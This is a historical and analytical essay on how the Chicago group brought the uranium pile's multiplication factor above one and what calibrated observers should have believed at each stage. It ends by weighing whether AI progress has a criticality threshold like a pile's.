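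Bothe's error still mattered because he had blamed carbon itself, so anyone who trusted his report had no reason to look for a purer kind. Hanle found a sugar that yielded carbon with practically no boron, but remarked that further work would be worthwhile only if the project was still considering carbon. Most likely, Bothe's result discouraged the search in 1941, and the project decided against graphite in 1942 because of supply and the hope of more heavy water. If so, knowing the Columbia figure in 1940 would have given Germany a reason to look for better graphite, but no source of it.

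### A reader in 1939 and a reader in 1942

At the end of 1939 an attentive outsider could follow the subject almost as well as a physicist at Columbia. The journals had reported that uranium releases more neutrons than it absorbs. They had also described the Paris experiment with uranium oxide and water, which implied a k of about 0.7. The main unknown was the moderator. Frisch, Halban and a colleague had shown in 1937 that carbon's absorption cross section was no more than about 10 millibarns, but that limit did not settle whether carbon would work. Turner, who would withhold his own paper six months later, mentioned an explosive chain reaction in a published review of the year's research.

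Newspaper readers knew about the prospect too, though accounts were often exaggerated. In May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across, according to Badash and colleagues. On 22 October, the day after the government's uranium committee first met, the same newspaper ran an article on replacing coal with atomic energy, which Atomic Insights' *Myth Buster* reproduces. The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, argued that there was no secret, because every large laboratory would get the same results.

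In November 1942 the same reader would have had little more evidence. Papers published since then had confirmed that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and reported the discovery of neptunium. But the best published evidence on k was still the Paris experiment of 1939, while the Chicago group already had enough data from small piles to design a critical one. Newspapers had got much of their fission news from journals and open meetings, so censorship of the physicists also limited what reporters could learn.

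The absence of papers on fission was good evidence that somebody thought the subject mattered for the war, but poor evidence of how close anyone was to a chain reaction. By the end of 1939, American physicists had noticed that Germany seemed to be restricting articles on fission. Breit's committee began withholding papers in June 1940, when nobody had built a pile with k∞ above one, and journals published just as little on fission two years later, when the Chicago group was about to succeed.

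Public evidence about the chain reaction therefore became scarcer as the threshold came closer. The war explains most of this. Fermi gave up his objection to secrecy only at Pegram's request, and Lawrence accepted censorship only as France was falling. In peacetime physicists would probably have gone on publishing, and outsiders could have watched k rise.

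## How did the Chicago group bring the multiplication factor above one?

In the autumn of 1941 the best lattice at Columbia University had a multiplication factor, k∞, of about 0.87, so no pile of that kind could have sustained a chain reaction, however large. A year later the group, now in Chicago, had lattices with a k∞ between 1.03 and 1.07. It had purified the uranium and graphite, tried different sizes and spacings of uranium lump, and obtained about six tons of uranium metal to use in place of oxide.

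### From water to graphite

Szilard and Fermi gave up on ordinary water because its hydrogen absorbs too many slow neutrons. In a 1954 talk at Columbia, printed in *Physics Today*, Fermi said that graphite slows neutrons less efficiently than water, but that physicists had known too little about its absorption to rule it out. Herbert Anderson recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Szilard assumed graphite would work because he thought any other assumption too risky.

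Other moderators were promising, but nobody could supply enough of them. Smyth records that no large quantity of heavy water would be available for months or years. Samuel Allison's group in Chicago found beryllium comparable to graphite, but beryllium was very hard to produce in quantity.

The government's first $6,000 paid for graphite in the spring of 1940. Fermi's group stacked it in columns about four feet square and ten feet high, with a neutron source at the bottom. If graphite absorbed neutrons strongly, few would get far up the column.

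To count the neutrons, the physicists placed detectors such as indium foil at different heights and measured how radioactive they became. Readings with and without a cadmium screen showed how many of the neutrons were slow. Practically all the neutrons had slowed down after about 40 centimetres of graphite. Well above that height, their density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each further distance b, called the relaxation length. In a tall square column of width a,

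1/b² = 2π²/a² + 1/ℓ²

The term with a describes neutrons that leak out through the sides. The term with ℓ, the diffusion length that Bothe later measured in Heidelberg, describes neutrons that the graphite absorbs.

The method is simple, but a small error in b, or in the corrections to it, could make ordinary graphite look twice as good as it was. In a column four feet wide, b would be about 25.3 centimetres if carbon's absorption cross section were 3 millibarns, the figure Columbia obtained in 1940. It would be about 23.3 centimetres if the cross section were 6.7 millibarns, the highest figure Fermi lists for any graphite in the Chicago pile.

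George Pegram wrote in an August 1940 memorandum, which Smyth quotes, that the experiments had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible and were even further from disproving it. He thought the signs were more favourable than before.

### Why lumps work better than a mixture

Placing the uranium in lumps lets many neutrons slow past the energies of resonance capture, at which uranium-238 readily absorbs them, while they are still in the graphite. A neutron typically keeps about 85 per cent of its energy when it hits a carbon nucleus, so it needs about 22 collisions to slow from 200 electronvolts to 6 electronvolts. In a uniform mixture, it may meet uranium-238 between any two of those collisions.

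The outer layer of a lump also shields the uranium inside, because it absorbs most of the arriving neutrons at the energies where uranium-238 captures them most strongly. In 1941 a Princeton team measured this effect by slowing neutrons from a cyclotron in a block of graphite and placing spheres of uranium or uranium oxide at various positions inside it (Creutz, Wilson and Wigner, 1941). Spheres further from the source were exposed to slower neutrons. The team found that it could express a sphere's total absorption as a "surface" effect plus a "mass" effect.

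For a given mass of uranium, larger lumps have less surface and so lose fewer neutrons to resonance capture. But fewer slow neutrons reach the middle of a large lump, so the graphite absorbs a larger share of them. Spacing the lumps further apart also increases absorption by the graphite, because neutrons travel through more of it before they meet uranium. Designers therefore had to balance two of the factors that make up k, p (the share of neutrons that escape resonance capture) and f (the share of slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs).

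The group had to find the best size and spacing of the uranium lumps in the lattice by experiment, because nobody had the accurate cross sections for every energy that a theorist would have needed to calculate them.

### How a small pile gives the k of a large one

Measuring η (neutrons released per absorption), f and p separately and multiplying them was too imprecise a way to predict k∞, as Fermi explained in his AIP talk. Each measurement could be wrong by 20 per cent, and three independent errors of that size combine to about 35 per cent. The best arrangement of graphite and natural uranium turned out to give a product of only about 1.1, so the group would have learned hardly anything from a result of 0.9 ± 0.3 or 1.1 ± 0.3. Fermi added that physicists' temperaments affected their figures, with optimists pushing them up and pessimists like him keeping them low.

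The group needed one experiment that measured the whole product. Around July 1941 it built a graphite cube about eight feet on each side in Schermerhorn Hall, where Pegram had found a large enough room. About seven tons of uranium oxide, packed in iron cans, were spread evenly through the graphite. That autumn the group built somewhat larger lattices and worked out how to calculate k∞ from them.

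The method resembles the one for plain graphite. A source at the bottom supplies neutrons, and their density falls off exponentially with height, which is why physicists called the apparatus an exponential pile. Absorption makes the density fall faster, while fission in the uranium makes it fall more slowly. If k∞ is close to one,

k∞ = 1 + M² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here M is the migration length, a measure of how far a neutron gets between its release and its absorption. If k∞ is exactly one, the uranium replaces every neutron that the lattice absorbs. The neutron density then falls only because neutrons leak out through the sides, so b depends only on the pile's width. If the density falls more slowly than this, k∞ is above one, even though the pile is far too small to become critical.

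The appendix to Fermi's report on the Chicago pile gives the readings for exponential pile No. 18, which had an effective width of 256.9 centimetres. Between foils about 126 centimetres apart, the corrected activity fell from 34,161 to 4,587 counts a minute, a factor of 7.45. So

b = 126 ÷ ln 7.45 ≈ 62.7 cm

If k∞ had been exactly one, b would have been 57.8 centimetres. The group estimated M² as 712 square centimetres from the density of the graphite and the proportion of slow neutrons, so

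k∞ = 1 + 712 × (0.000299 − 0.000254) = 1.032

A one per cent error in b would change this result by only about 0.004. Even a 20 per cent error in M² would change it by about 0.006, because M² multiplies a small difference. The exponential pile was therefore far more informative than three separate measurements, each with a 20 per cent error.

### From 0.87 to 1.07

Smyth thought that the fastest route to plutonium early in 1942 would probably have been to build a full-size pile to the best available design and see whether it worked, but the materials did not become available for nearly nine months. The group used the time to test small piles. Before finishing the final pile, it built thirty that could not become critical, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic Pile*. The table lists the values that Smyth and Fermi give for k∞.

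| Date | Uranium | Graphite | k∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941, Columbia | Commercial black oxide, 2 to 5 per cent impurities | Commercial | about 0.87 |
| About May 1942 | Black oxide, under 1 per cent impurities | Not specified | about 0.98 |
| July 1942, pile No. 9 | Oxide purified with ether | Not specified | 1.007 |
| Later in 1942, pile No. 18 | Pressed lumps of purified oxide | Speer | 1.032 |
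| Later in 1942, pile No. 27 | The same | AGOT | 1.039 |
| Later in 1942, pile No. 29 | Metal cylinders in four layers | The best AGOT | 1.07 |

When Fermi reported 0.87, everyone agreed that purer materials and a better lattice would raise it, but nobody could say for certain that it would exceed one.

Smyth links the rise from 0.87 to 0.98 to a cleaner grade of oxide, which contained only a few parts per million of boron. Better oxide was probably the main cause, but its exact contribution is unclear because the multiplication factor also depends on the graphite, and the group was varying the size, density and spacing of the lumps during the same months.

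A chemical process for purifying uranium brought k∞ above one. J. I. Hoffman, at the National Bureau of Standards, showed that a single extraction with ether removed the impurities from uranyl nitrate, a uranium salt. The Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St Louis began delivering oxide purified this way in July 1942, at 30 tons a month. Pile No. 9 used this oxide and was the first with a k∞ above one.

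Purer graphite also raised the multiplication factor. On advice from the Bureau of Standards, the National Carbon and Speer companies produced graphite that absorbed about 20 per cent fewer neutrons than standard commercial graphite. Piles No. 18 and No. 27 differed only in their graphite. Switching from Speer's graphite, with a cross section of about 5.5 millibarns, to National Carbon's AGOT, with about 5, raised k∞ by 0.007.

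That comparison understates the benefit of purification, because both brands were already better than ordinary graphite. In pile No. 18 the uranium absorbed about 87 per cent of the slow neutrons. If the graphite had been as absorbent as the worst in the Chicago pile, at 6.7 millibarns, the uranium would have absorbed about 84 per cent and k∞ would have been about 1.00, by a rough calculation. Pure oxide in ordinary graphite would therefore have left k∞ about where it was in July.

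Metal gave the largest of the later gains. Little was available, so the group replaced only four layers of oxide with metal in an existing design. The activity fell by a factor of 6.22 between positions below and above those layers, compared with 7.02 when all the layers were oxide. This corresponds to an increase of 0.03 in k∞. Some of the gain came from using the least absorbent graphite available around the metal. But metal had a clear advantage, because it is about three times as dense as the pressed oxide and contains no oxygen. A metal cylinder had only about half as much surface per gram of uranium as a lump of oxide, so it lost fewer neutrons to resonance capture.

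At the end of 1941 only a few grams of good uranium metal existed. Westinghouse made it from a salt whose production depended on sunlight, and the metal cost about $1,000 a pound. By November 1942 Westinghouse was using a different salt, the price had fallen to $22 a pound, and the company had delivered more than 6,000 pounds. Iowa State College at Ames had made over a ton by a simpler and cheaper process.

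A k∞ of 1.007 proved that a critical pile was possible, but not that anyone could afford one. The critical radius of a sphere is

R = π × M ÷ √(k∞ − 1)

With M² at about 700 square centimetres, a pile with a k∞ of 1.007 needs a radius of about 10 metres to become critical. The pile the group built had an average k∞ of about 1.054 and an effective radius of 3.55 metres. At 1.007, it would have needed roughly twenty times as much uranium and graphite. The improvements after July therefore decided whether the group could build a critical pile in 1942.

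Arthur Compton, the project's director, had predicted on 1 July, before the test of pile No. 9, that purified oxide and graphite could reach a multiplication factor of 1.04 to 1.05 if the builders removed the air, whose nitrogen absorbs neutrons. The best oxide lattice reached 1.039 with the air still in it, so his forecast was close.

### Building Chicago Pile-1

The group built the pile in a squash court at Stagg Field, the university's sports ground. According to Fermi's report, the pile contained about 385 short tons of graphite and 46 of uranium and uranium oxide. Workers planed about 40,000 graphite bricks with woodworking machines and drilled 22,000 holes to hold lumps of oxide. Presses squeezed the oxide powder into rough spheres with a force of 150 to 175 tons.

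The bricks were 4⅛ inches square in cross section. Layers that held lumps of uranium alternated with layers of solid graphite, so the lumps formed a cubic lattice with a spacing of 8¼ inches. A wooden frame supported the structure, which the designers planned as a sphere 26 feet across with about 75 layers.

The Chicago group put the best materials in the middle, where neutrons are most numerous. A material's effect on the pile's k depends on the volume it fills and on the square of the neutron density there. The uranium metal, which went in the centre, made up only about 13 per cent of the combined weight of metal and oxide, but Fermi calculated that it had 39 per cent of the influence on the pile's average k∞. Heavier pieces of metal would have had a higher k∞, but he kept them to six pounds so that the metal would fill more of the central region. The group surrounded the metal with oxide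 in AGOT graphite, then oxide in Speer graphite, and finally a shell of the poorest graphite.

The builders also surrounded the pile with a tent of rubberised balloon cloth. If k had fallen short, they could have sealed the tent and pumped out the air, as Compton's forecast assumed. They never needed to, but air still affected k slightly, and operators made small adjustments to the rods, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

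Cadmium strips in slots through the pile held k below one, and any one strip was enough to do this. The pile also had two safety rods and a motor-driven control rod of boron steel. If the number of neutrons rose above a set limit, a magnet released a catch and a 100-pound weight pulled in the main safety rod. The safety rods took about two seconds to go in and the control rod about twenty.

### Predicting the critical layer

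As the pile grew, a counter in the eleventh layer gave a continuous reading and could set off an alarm. To forecast when the pile would become critical, the group used indium foils exposed overnight. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity, a ratio that reaches zero when the pile becomes critical.

Fermi's readings can be used to reconstruct what a simple forecast would have predicted at each stage. Each row below shows where a straight line through two of his ratios reaches zero. These forecasts are reconstructions, since Fermi plotted the whole curve rather than using two points at a time.

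| Layers built | Ratio | Earlier ratio | Fall per layer | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 270 | 390 at layer 15 | 12.0 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 149 | 270 at layer 25 | 11.0 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 70 | 149 at layer 36 | 8.8 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 25 | 70 at layer 45 | 7.5 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 9.5 | 25 at layer 51 | 5.2 | 55.8 |

The pile became critical at about layer 56. The forecast made at layer 25 was about eight layers too low, and the error shrank to less than one layer in later forecasts. All the forecasts were too low because the ratio fell more and more slowly as the pile grew. The error was on the safe side, because anyone relying on a straight-line forecast would have taken precautions too soon.

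The readings also showed early on that the pile would need fewer than the planned 75 layers. Smyth says it became critical at three-quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. Most of the difference was a deliberate margin. The k∞ values from the small exponential piles, averaged over the materials used, account for only about three extra layers, because they imply an effective radius of about 3.67 metres instead of 3.55. Fermi concluded that the k∞ values from those piles were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004.

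Well before the critical layer, the builders inserted cadmium strips, which they took out once a day to check how close the pile was to criticality. They stopped at layer 57 and made the top layers smaller than planned.

### 2 December 1942

Tests on the afternoon of 1 December indicated that the pile was very close to ready, according to OSTI. The next day George Weil withdrew the last cadmium rod in stages, on Fermi's orders. While the multiplication factor, k, was below one, the neutron count rose after each movement and then levelled off. The count levels off very slowly when the pile is just below critical, so the physicists had to watch for some time to tell whether it would keep rising.

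In mid-afternoon the neutron intensity kept rising. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* describes Fermi closing his slide rule and announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining. The group then watched for 28 minutes until he ordered a rod back in at 3:53, which would put the announcement at about 3:25. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* says the pile went critical at 3:42. The accounts also differ on how the run ended. Fermi wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device pulled in the rods when the output reached about half a watt. His report is the better evidence, since he wrote it during the war and included the recorder's chart.

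With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations

If every neutron were prompt, a generation in a graphite pile would last one or two thousandths of a second, and the output would double about every two seconds. Delayed neutrons, about one per cent of the total, slowed the doubling to about once a minute.

The output cannot have doubled every minute for the whole 28 minutes, since that would have multiplied it by more than 200 million. The pile had been producing about 0.003 watts at layer 54, by Fermi's conversion from foil readings to power, and needed only seven or eight doublings to reach half a watt. The rod was probably partly inserted for much of the time. Fermi found that with a rod only a centimetre from the critical position, the output took hours to change appreciably.

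### Was anyone surprised?

People who had followed the measurements expected the pile to become critical. According to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, Fermi had lectured weekly since September on the measurements that would show when the pile would become critical. On 2 December he was confident enough to stop for lunch before the final steps. In *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, Albert Wattenberg (1993) calls the day's work a quantitative experiment in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and every measurement.

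The group was less sure how the pile would behave once it was critical. Fermi's calculations had convinced Compton that a runaway reaction was not a danger, but the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, quoted by OSTI, later called the experiment a "gamble" in such a densely populated area. The team that built the controls wrote that it had made them elaborate because it did not know how the first pile would behave. The operators seldom used the automatic system.

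## What would a well-calibrated observer have believed at each stage?

A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the things they give a ten per cent chance happen. A well-calibrated observer in February 1939 could reasonably have thought that nobody would sustain a chain reaction. By the middle of 1940, more than two years before the Chicago pile became critical, the same observer should have thought success more likely than not, given access to the measurements.

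### Four conditions

Sustaining a chain reaction in natural uranium required four things. A reaction started by a neutron had to release further neutrons. Uranium had to release more than one neutron for each one it absorbed (η above one). A moderator had to absorb few enough neutrons for the reaction to continue. Industry had to supply pure uranium and moderator by the ton.

Suppose an observer in early February 1939 has heard of fission but not that it releases neutrons. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody at the time wrote down such figures. Each assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

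| Condition | Probability | Main evidence | Belief once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutron reaction releases neutrons | 0.5 | Paris and New York, March 1939 | 21% |
| η exceeds one | 0.5 | Columbia tank, summer 1939 | 42% |
| A moderator absorbs little enough | 0.6 | Columbia graphite, spring 1940 | 70% |
| Pure material is available in quantity | 0.7 | Deliveries during 1942 | 100% |

The chance that all four conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105. When an experiment confirms a condition, that condition's probability becomes one. Learning that fission releases neutrons therefore doubles the observer's estimate, from 10.5 to 21 per cent.

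The starting figure is a rough estimate. Raising all four probabilities by 0.1 gives 20 per cent, and lowering them by 0.1 gives 5 per cent. In 1933, before anyone knew of fission, the first probability should have been much lower. If it was 0.1, the product of the four was about 2 per cent, and the discovery of fission alone raised the product fivefold.

The evidence was also messier than the table. The third and fourth conditions overlapped, because the graphite's neutron absorption depended on its purity. Columbia's 1940 graphite figure was too favourable, and the observer should have lost some confidence in autumn 1941, when the best lattice gave a k∞ of only 0.87. Nobody could be sure of the third condition until pile No. 9 gave a k∞ above one in July 1942.

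An observer who watched only for energy would have missed the rise in the justified probability from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 before the Chicago pile ran in December 1942. No earlier experiment produced energy worth collecting, and the pile itself reached only about half a watt on its first day. A reader of the journals could follow the first two steps of that rise but not the last two, because the results for graphite and the small piles were secret. That reader had little reason to go much beyond 42 per cent.

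Multiplying probabilities in this way can mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI endangers humanity, warns in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing what must go right and leaving out the alternatives. The objection applies here if the 0.6 refers to graphite alone. Suppose that heavy water had a 50 per cent chance of working if graphite failed, and that enriching the uranium in uranium-235 had a 30 per cent chance of raising η above one if it was otherwise below. Heavy water then raises the third probability to 0.8, enrichment raises the second to 0.65, and the product becomes about 18 per cent. That is a substantial correction, but a sustained chain reaction would still have looked improbable in February 1939.

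Belief rises steadily like this only when the idea turns out to work. Of 1,000 ideas that started with these probabilities, 500 would fail the first test, 250 the second, 100 the third and 45 the fourth, and 105 would succeed. In February 1939 the observer should have thought the next measurement was as likely to rule out a chain reaction as to double its probability.

### What people actually judged

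Most of the judgments in this table come from the survey by Badash and colleagues. Vannevar Bush's forecast comes from Alex Wellerstein's interview with Grace.

| Date | Judgment | Evidence then available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1933 | Rutherford: atomic power is "moonshine" | Nearly all protons miss the nucleus | Right about accelerators; a pile ran in 1942 |
| 1934 | Landau: a neutron reaction that releases neutrons would be enough | No such reaction known | Right |
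| Jan 1936 | Bohr: the goal is getting "remoter" | Neutrons transform nuclei; fission unknown | Fission found within three years |
| Dec 1938 | Szilard gives up his patent | Beryllium and indium had failed | He reversed this a month later |
| Feb 1939 | Fermi: 10 per cent | Fission confirmed; no neutrons seen from it | Neutrons seen in March |
| March 1939 | Pegram: an explosive is unlikely | First neutrons from fission | Bomb in 1945 |
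| April 1939 | Thomson: power has an even chance, an explosive far less | Paris estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission | Pile in 1942, bomb in 1945 |
| April 1939 | Bohr: a bomb would take a country's entire efforts | Critical mass unknown | Bomb project cost $2 billion |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee: a uranium bomb is practicable | Cross sections from Liverpool | Uranium bomb in 1945 |
| July 1942 | Compton: k∞ of 1.04 to 1.05, with the air removed | Small piles with k∞ up to about 0.98 | 1.039, with the air still in |
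| Late 1942 | Bush: $400 million, with bombs from about the end of 1944 | Pile and separation research | $2 billion, July 1945 |

Of the people in the table, only Fermi and Thomson gave anything like a probability, and they were answering different questions, so we cannot tell from this record whether physicists as a group were well calibrated. One outcome also does not show that Fermi was poorly calibrated. If one forecaster gives an event 10 per cent, another gives it 50, and it happens, the result favours the second forecaster by five to one. That is some evidence against the first, but a tenth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10 per cent still happen.

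Thomson's estimate of an even chance is close to the worked example's figure for April 1939, about 42 per cent. That figure assumes the first two conditions were probably met. Thomson could assume the same, because the Paris letter that impressed him reported more neutrons in the tank with uranium than without it.

Forecasts improved once they concerned a quantity that people were already measuring. Compton extrapolated k∞ from a series of small piles and came close. Bush had to forecast an industrial project, which cost five times his estimate. His date was only about half a year too early, but Wellerstein calls that accuracy something of a coincidence, because the project did not go quite as Bush had expected.

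Before anyone knew the mechanism, people could not predict when humanity would control atomic energy. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was certain that it would happen, but thought it might come soon or after a century. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon. Both were right that it would happen. But there had been optimists since at least 1900, when the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycles. Anyone who trusted them and expected success soon would have been wrong for four decades.

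If Peierls remembered it correctly, Landau's remark was more useful than a predicted date. A forecaster who followed it would have expected nothing from charged particles, but would have changed their mind as soon as somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons.

### Is an expert's dismissal weak evidence?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retell the exchange between Szilard, Rabi and Fermi in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about the dangers of AI. They conclude that someone can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change. They ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for saying "Nuts!" They say a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking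 about, but that ten per cent is not remote.

They are right about ten per cent, and would be right even if the chain reaction had failed. Their case against Fermi's intuition is weaker, partly because they go straight from Szilard's idea of 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" without mentioning the discovery of fission. This makes Fermi seem to dismiss chain reactions in general, when he was talking about a newly discovered reaction from which nobody had yet detected neutrons. They also say he remained a sceptic almost until he oversaw the first pile. That is hard to reconcile with his lectures, which began in September 1942, on how the measurements would show when the pile was about to become critical.

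Yudkowsky argues in a 2013 essay that Fermi had no physical reason to give a chain reaction only a ten per cent chance, because it was the default projection from what physicists already knew, and only a new physical fact could have shown it to be impossible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. Yudkowsky also says that about two years before the pile worked, Fermi put nuclear energy fifty years away, but he is writing from memory and gives no source.

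The test about new physical facts does not distinguish the two sides in February 1939, because the number of neutrons released per fission was still unknown. Known physics did not rule out a value of 1.5 instead of 2.42. At 1.5, η (the number of neutrons released per neutron absorbed in the uranium) would have been below one, and no pile of natural uranium could have worked. The test works better from the summer of 1939, when physicists knew that η exceeded one and the remaining obstacles were absorption and purity.

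Yudkowsky also credits Szilard and Rabi with seeing the logic in advance and assigning higher probabilities than Fermi did. In the conversation he quotes, neither gives a figure. Rabi objected to calling ten per cent remote, but he may have accepted the figure itself. Szilard was more worried than Fermi, but less than two months earlier he had been ready to abandon his patent.

Yudkowsky largely conceded this in a follow-up, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Readers had persuaded him that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on the earth containing a significant amount of uranium-235, since even plutonium had to be made in a reactor that ran on uranium-235. He accepted that an estimate of ten per cent might have been justifiable, though he could not see why it should be ten rather than two or fifty.

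The margin was indeed narrow. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so only about one per cent of the earth's original supply is left. If the half-life had been a tenth as long, practically none would remain. But Fermi can hardly have reasoned this way, because he at first guessed that slow neutrons were splitting uranium-238. Conceding that the margin was narrow makes his number look better but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* leaves the point out.

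It does answer another defence of Fermi, that the earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible. This resembles Frisch's argument from the survival of uranium ore, and Yudkowsky and Soares rightly reject it for the same reason. They also say that because the conclusion was false, such arguments only show how easy it is to argue plausibly against something true. This is hindsight, because an argument that lowers the chance of something to ten per cent may be a good one even if the thing then happens.

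How much an expert's dismissal should lower confidence in an idea depends on how often experts dismiss ideas that work and how often they dismiss ideas that fail. Suppose they dismiss 60 per cent of workable ideas and 90 per cent of unworkable ones. A dismissal then multiplies the odds that an idea works by 60/90, which lowers a 10 per cent chance to about 7 per cent. If experts dismiss both kinds equally often, a dismissal should not change the estimate. Nobody can estimate these rates from the story of Szilard and Fermi, which people retell only because the idea worked.

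Szilard's own failures supply some of the missing cases. After the "moonshine" speech, he visited Rutherford and proposed a two-stage chain. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and each proton would split a lithium nucleus into two more alpha particles. Even if one particle in a million hit its target at each stage, k would be only about two in a million million. Szilard told Edward Teller that Rutherford threw him out of the office. Rutherford was right to reject this scheme, and a sceptic would also have been right to doubt Szilard's ideas about beryllium and indium.

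Wellerstein likewise defends the people who dismissed Szilard's patent. He told Grace that there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea workable, and wondered whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". He later answered a reader of his blog, Restricted Data, who objected that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so Szilard's reliance on them was no sign of a crank. Wellerstein replied that speculating about such particles was fine, but seeking a patent on processes that needed them was odd.

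Wellerstein's view is compatible with the 2 per cent in the worked example for 1933, because a person can have no good reason to think an idea workable and still be wrong to treat it as impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord's position in *The Precipice* is about right. He writes that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason for scepticism about a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", a passage Michael Aird quotes with strong agreement in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Ord (2022) also urges caution in learning from the bomb, because the development of such a technology depends partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

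### What a ten per cent chance justified

Even if Fermi's estimate was accurate, his response to it could have been mistaken. George Pegram thought uranium was unlikely to yield an explosive, but he wrote to the Navy in March 1939 that the possibility had to be explored. Thomson took the same view a month later and went to the British government.

Fermi and Szilard disagreed about the odds, but both immediately set out to look for the neutrons. Szilard's experiment took $2,000 of borrowed money and an afternoon. A test that cheap was worth running whether the chance of a chain reaction was 2, 10 or 50 per cent. Their disagreement mattered more when deciding whether to keep results secret, because secrecy had a drawback for science.

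A precaution also has to work. If the harm H has a probability p, and the precaution has a chance q of preventing it, then the precaution is worth its drawback D when

p × q × H > D

If the harm has a ten per cent chance of occurring, a precaution that is certain to prevent it is justified when the harm is more than ten times the precaution's drawback. If the precaution works only one time in five, the harm must be more than fifty times the drawback. A forecaster can therefore estimate the probability correctly and still choose precautions that achieve little.

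MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard and says that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. She concluded that Szilard was right that a chain reaction was achievable, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any yet made, and that it might matter in the war with Germany. In her account, his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may have made little difference, because that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter he drafted with Einstein led to a government committee, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

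MIRI exists to reduce a risk it believes it can foresee, so it had reason to hope for a more encouraging result, which makes its mixed verdict easier to trust. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter much affected when the bomb was made. He points out that the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission, and that it was the British who convinced Bush in 1941 that a bomb was practical.

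Szilard, Bohr and Bush also foresaw during the war that the bomb would set off an arms race. Bush pressed Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to support international control before any other country had the weapon. Support for international control was common even among military men until relations with the Soviet Union soured. The arms race then took place as predicted, without international control.

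## Does AI research have a threshold like that of a uranium pile?

Simple models of AI research have a threshold between progress that slows down and progress that speeds up, whereas a uranium pile's threshold is between a reaction that dies out and one that grows. Estimates disagree about which side of the threshold AI research would fall on, and nobody has a theory of AI progress like the one that let Fermi predict the layer at which his pile would become critical.

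### The argument from Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the comparison in a debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. He pointed to the huge difference in a pile's behaviour between a k of 0.999 and 1.001. With a steady source of neutrons, the reaction levels off at 0.999, but at 1.001 it keeps growing until something stops it. The pile's behaviour can therefore change abruptly even if its builders add graphite and uranium at an even pace.

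*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book (on the If Anyone Builds It website), emphasises how narrow the safe range was. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006. At about 0.65 per cent above one, the reaction would have sustained itself without the delayed neutrons that kept its growth slow. At a k of 1.02, the output would have doubled roughly every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it by pushing in a rod by hand. Fermi knew this and kept k well below these levels. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his understanding kept Chicago safe, and say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

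They also imagine a sceptic who says that every growing process hits a limit, and that scientists cannot agree where the danger starts. They answer that a limit may be too high to help, and that disagreement about the threshold is a reason to worry more. Both replies are sound, but they only show that an unknown threshold should not reassure us. They do not establish whether AI research has a threshold like a pile's.

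Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a single pile going critical. It is easy to confuse with the jump in explosive power between 1940, when nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and 1945, when the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the analogy has nothing to do with this jump, which came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy and has no obvious counterpart in AI. Grace also writes that little happens in a pile before it goes critical. This is true of its useful power, but the neutron count in Chicago rose about 300-fold between layers 15 and 54.

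A reader of the debate with Christiano objected that a pile has two variables, k and the number of neutrons. The materials fix k, and the number of neutrons grows or shrinks without changing it. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one variable, capability, which determines its own growth rate. The reader thought fire was a better analogy, because a fire either has enough heat to keep itself going or does not.

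The objection matters because a constant k gives exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If capability affects its own growth rate, each doubling can take more or less time than the one before. Fire is also an inexact match, because it needs a certain temperature to catch, whereas the standard growth model has no particular level of capability at which progress takes off.

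### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are often using different definitions. Two economists describe the range in a research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI systems to the research that improves them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement.

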